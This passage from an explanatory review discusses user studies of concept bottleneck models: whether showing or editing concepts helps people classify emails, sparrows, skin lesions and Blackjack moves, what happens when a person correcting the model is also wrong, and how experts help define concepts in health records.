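| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, a prediction counted as correct if the scene with the highest score was the classifier's choice. The researchers used only photographs for which the right ticks would produce that result, so errors came from concepts that people missed or ticked by mistake. Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but did not improve predictions. Even the shortest list was less than five points better than example images, a small difference given how much individual scores varied.

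When participants weighed simplicity against how often an explanation matched the classifier, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 based on these stated preferences, but the times and recognition rates support a shorter list. The bird models of Koh and colleagues use 112 concepts.

### Better decisions with six concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used only six concepts and measured people's own decisions. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified 10 items with one of four levels of help. The model was right about eight of the 10, so anyone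 who accepted all its answers would have scored 80%.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, but showing concepts gave no measurable improvement over showing the model's answer alone. With sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. But those groups did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer, so the evidence that the concepts helped is weak. They also scored only two or three points higher than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

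Concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes in the email study but not clearly in the sparrow study. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. On misclassified sparrows, the overall figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time without help and about 50% with fixed concepts, but each person saw only two such birds and the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit with sparrows came from the birds the model classified correctly, where seeing the concepts raised people's accuracy from 74% to 90%.

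About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. The people who edited may have been more diligent, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding people who never edited made no difference with emails. However, diligence may help more when the evidence is a visible stripe than when it is the tone of an email.

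### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with dermatology expertise. Each clinician classified 10 skin images as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each. It was right about 70% of these images.

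The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. The seven who moved a slider scored 78.6%, and the five who didn't scored 78.0%. Six clinicians also saw maps of the image regions that had influenced the model, and they scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for the other six. This difference is in the same direction as the result for radiologists looking for lung lesions, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance. None of the clinicians made diagnoses without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

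When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by supplying true concept values, the knee and some bird models became more accurate. The clinicians' changes often made the concept values more accurate, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and diagnostic accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the concepts differently than a clinician would. Clinicians also moved sliders to see what would happen, so some changes weren't meant as corrections.

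The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Showing players concepts such as the hand's total value raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Editing the concepts did not significantly increase the share further.

Several differences between the studies could explain why concepts looked more useful for sparrows and Blackjack than for skin conditions. The clinicians already knew how to diagnose these conditions, while most people have never tried to identify a Savannah sparrow. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible, checked the labels by hand and let people switch each concept on or off. The clinicians had almost four times as many concepts and had to interpret slider positions such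 as 0.6. The studies also differ greatly in size, and a benefit as large as the one for sparrows could go undetected among 12 clinicians.

Furby and colleagues also cite a study by Mysore and colleagues in which users edited the concepts a system used to recommend documents, and the recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. The concepts described the users' own interests, so the users would have known more about them than the model did.

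### When the person correcting the model is also wrong

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no values for 10 concepts on each of 100 x-rays and gets 90% of them right, so 100 of the 1,000 values are wrong. A radiologist who judges the same concepts is right 85% of the time. If she changes every value she disagrees with, all 1,000 values will match her own judgments, and 150 will be wrong. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, she will correct 85 of the model's wrong values but change 135 of its right values to wrong ones.

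She can do better by correcting only the values the model predicts with the least confidence. Suppose the model marks 200 values as uncertain and gets 120 of them (60%) right. The other 800 contain only 20 mistakes.

| Values she replaces | Her accuracy on them | Values wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 85% | 150 |
| The 200 uncertain ones | 85% | 50 |
| The 200 uncertain ones | 55% | 110 |

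In the third row, concept accuracy rises to 95%. In the last row, the x-rays that confuse the model also confuse her, and concept accuracy falls to 89%, although she could still be right 85% of the time overall. Selective correction helps only if she is more accurate than the model on the values she replaces. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) argues more generally that the value of interventions depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to look at. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats when to defer to an inaccurate expert as something a model can learn.

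Participants in Bogani and colleagues' studies changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, and for emails, 22% and 9%. At these rates, editing improves the sparrow values overall only if the model gets fewer than about 87% of them right, and the email values only if it gets fewer than about 71% right. If each edit changed a different value, the number of edits implies that the model got roughly 61% of the sparrow concepts and 81% of the email concepts right. Editing would then have improved the sparrow concepts and slightly worsened the email ones. This fits the final decisions, which were more accurate where people had made an edit than where they hadn't for sparrows (88% compared with 79%), but not for emails.

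People are also sometimes unsure whether a concept applies. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people recruited online to describe two bird photographs each, covering 28 features such as beak shape. Participants could split an answer between options, for example 70% "dagger" and 30% "pointed". Most were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that features they called 70% likely were present about 70% of the time, but a few were far off. On average, people overestimated the probability of likely features and underestimated that of unlikely ones.

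When the researchers entered these answers as corrections, some changed a wrong species to the right one and others did the reverse. Training the model on uncertain labels reduced the harm, though too much uncertainty made the model worse. The participants weren't ornithologists, and about half the photographs were ones that the models usually got wrong, so an expert with ordinary photographs would probably do less harm.

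The workers who originally labelled the bird photographs could choose the word "probably", but that doesn't solve the problem, because Collins and colleagues found that the model's accuracy could change dramatically depending on the number they substituted for the word.

A stricter bottleneck does not protect against a person's mistakes. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that gain more from correct interventions also lose more from incorrect ones. Closing a side channel gives the radiologist's corrections more effect on the model's prediction, whether they are right or wrong.

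### Trust that a familiar name has not earned

The explanation "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" sounds good but may not describe how an image network recognised the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could learn such concepts from a network's features. "Bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower", "countertop" or "bathtub", all of which a post-hoc method had used to explain it. The network may therefore have recognised the room without first recognising its fittings. A strict concept bottleneck has to calculate the concept values before it predicts the room, but information about the room can still leak into the value called "toilet".

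Over-reliance is hard to measure. The clinicians agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images where they didn't move the sliders, although it was right only 70% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust. But a clinician and a model that are both usually right will often agree, and clinicians had less reason to move the sliders when they agreed with the model. The accuracy and agreement figures for all the images imply that the clinicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in roughly half the cases it got wrong. The study had no group of clinicians working without the model, so it can't show how many of those mistakes the model caused.

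Editing can also produce agreement that is weak evidence of learning. When blackjack players moved the sliders, they agreed with the model's first recommendation 76.7% of the time and with its final recommendation 83.3% of the time. Some of them may have learned from the model, but a player who already wants another card can also move the sliders until the model recommends one, and then feel more confident in her choice.

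Working with the concepts may make some people more cautious. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, participants who edited concepts were less inclined to say that the system could outperform a novice than those who saw only the answer. The two groups showed no such difference on the other seven questions about trust. Seeing the model miss an obvious striped chest is a good reason to trust it less, but people need to look at the photograph to notice the mistake.

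### Concepts that an expert helps to define

In all these experiments, people received finished concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a method in which an expert helps build them. The method works on health records, which consist of thousands of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Each concept is a list of codes. The expert starts the list for "anxiety", for example, with one code, such as generalised anxiety. The software then proposes another code that would improve the prediction and resembles codes the expert has already accepted. The expert accepts or rejects it, and the cycle repeats.

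Lage and Doshi-Velez tested their interactive method on patients with depression, predicting who would receive an atypical antipsychotic drug within a year of their first antidepressant. They simulated the expert's feedback. After 10 proposals per concept, concept accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 64.8% for the better of two other interactive methods. The final predictions were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67.0% for a random forest, a standard opaque method. They acknowledge that they did not test the method extensively with users.

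Another version of the work, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, adds an interview with a practising psychiatrist who used the system to define insomnia, anxiety and overweight. The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous" and tolerated some irrelevant suggestions, such as a skin discolouration code for insomnia. Codes related to a concept but not clearly part of it, such as type 2 diabetes for "overweight", were harder to judge. The interview covered how easy the suggestions were to judge and how relevant they were, but not whether the finished model would improve a prescription.

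The finished list for "overweight" included two codes for type 2 diabetes and one for a diabetes drug. A patient counted as overweight if codes on the list appeared more than once, so two diabetes records were enough without any record of obesity. In the final model, "overweight" slightly lowered the predicted chance of an antipsychotic. A doctor who saw only the name could draw the wrong conclusion about body weight, but one who opened the list, which a neural network's concept doesn't have, could find the problem in seconds.

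An expert who rejects a definition needs a replacement. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a method that proposes several sets of concepts that each explain the data, so that the expert can choose the one that makes most sense. On health records, the method found four of five predefined concepts without using labels for them. A psychiatrist could use it to look for a version of "overweight" that does not depend on diabetes, if the records support one.
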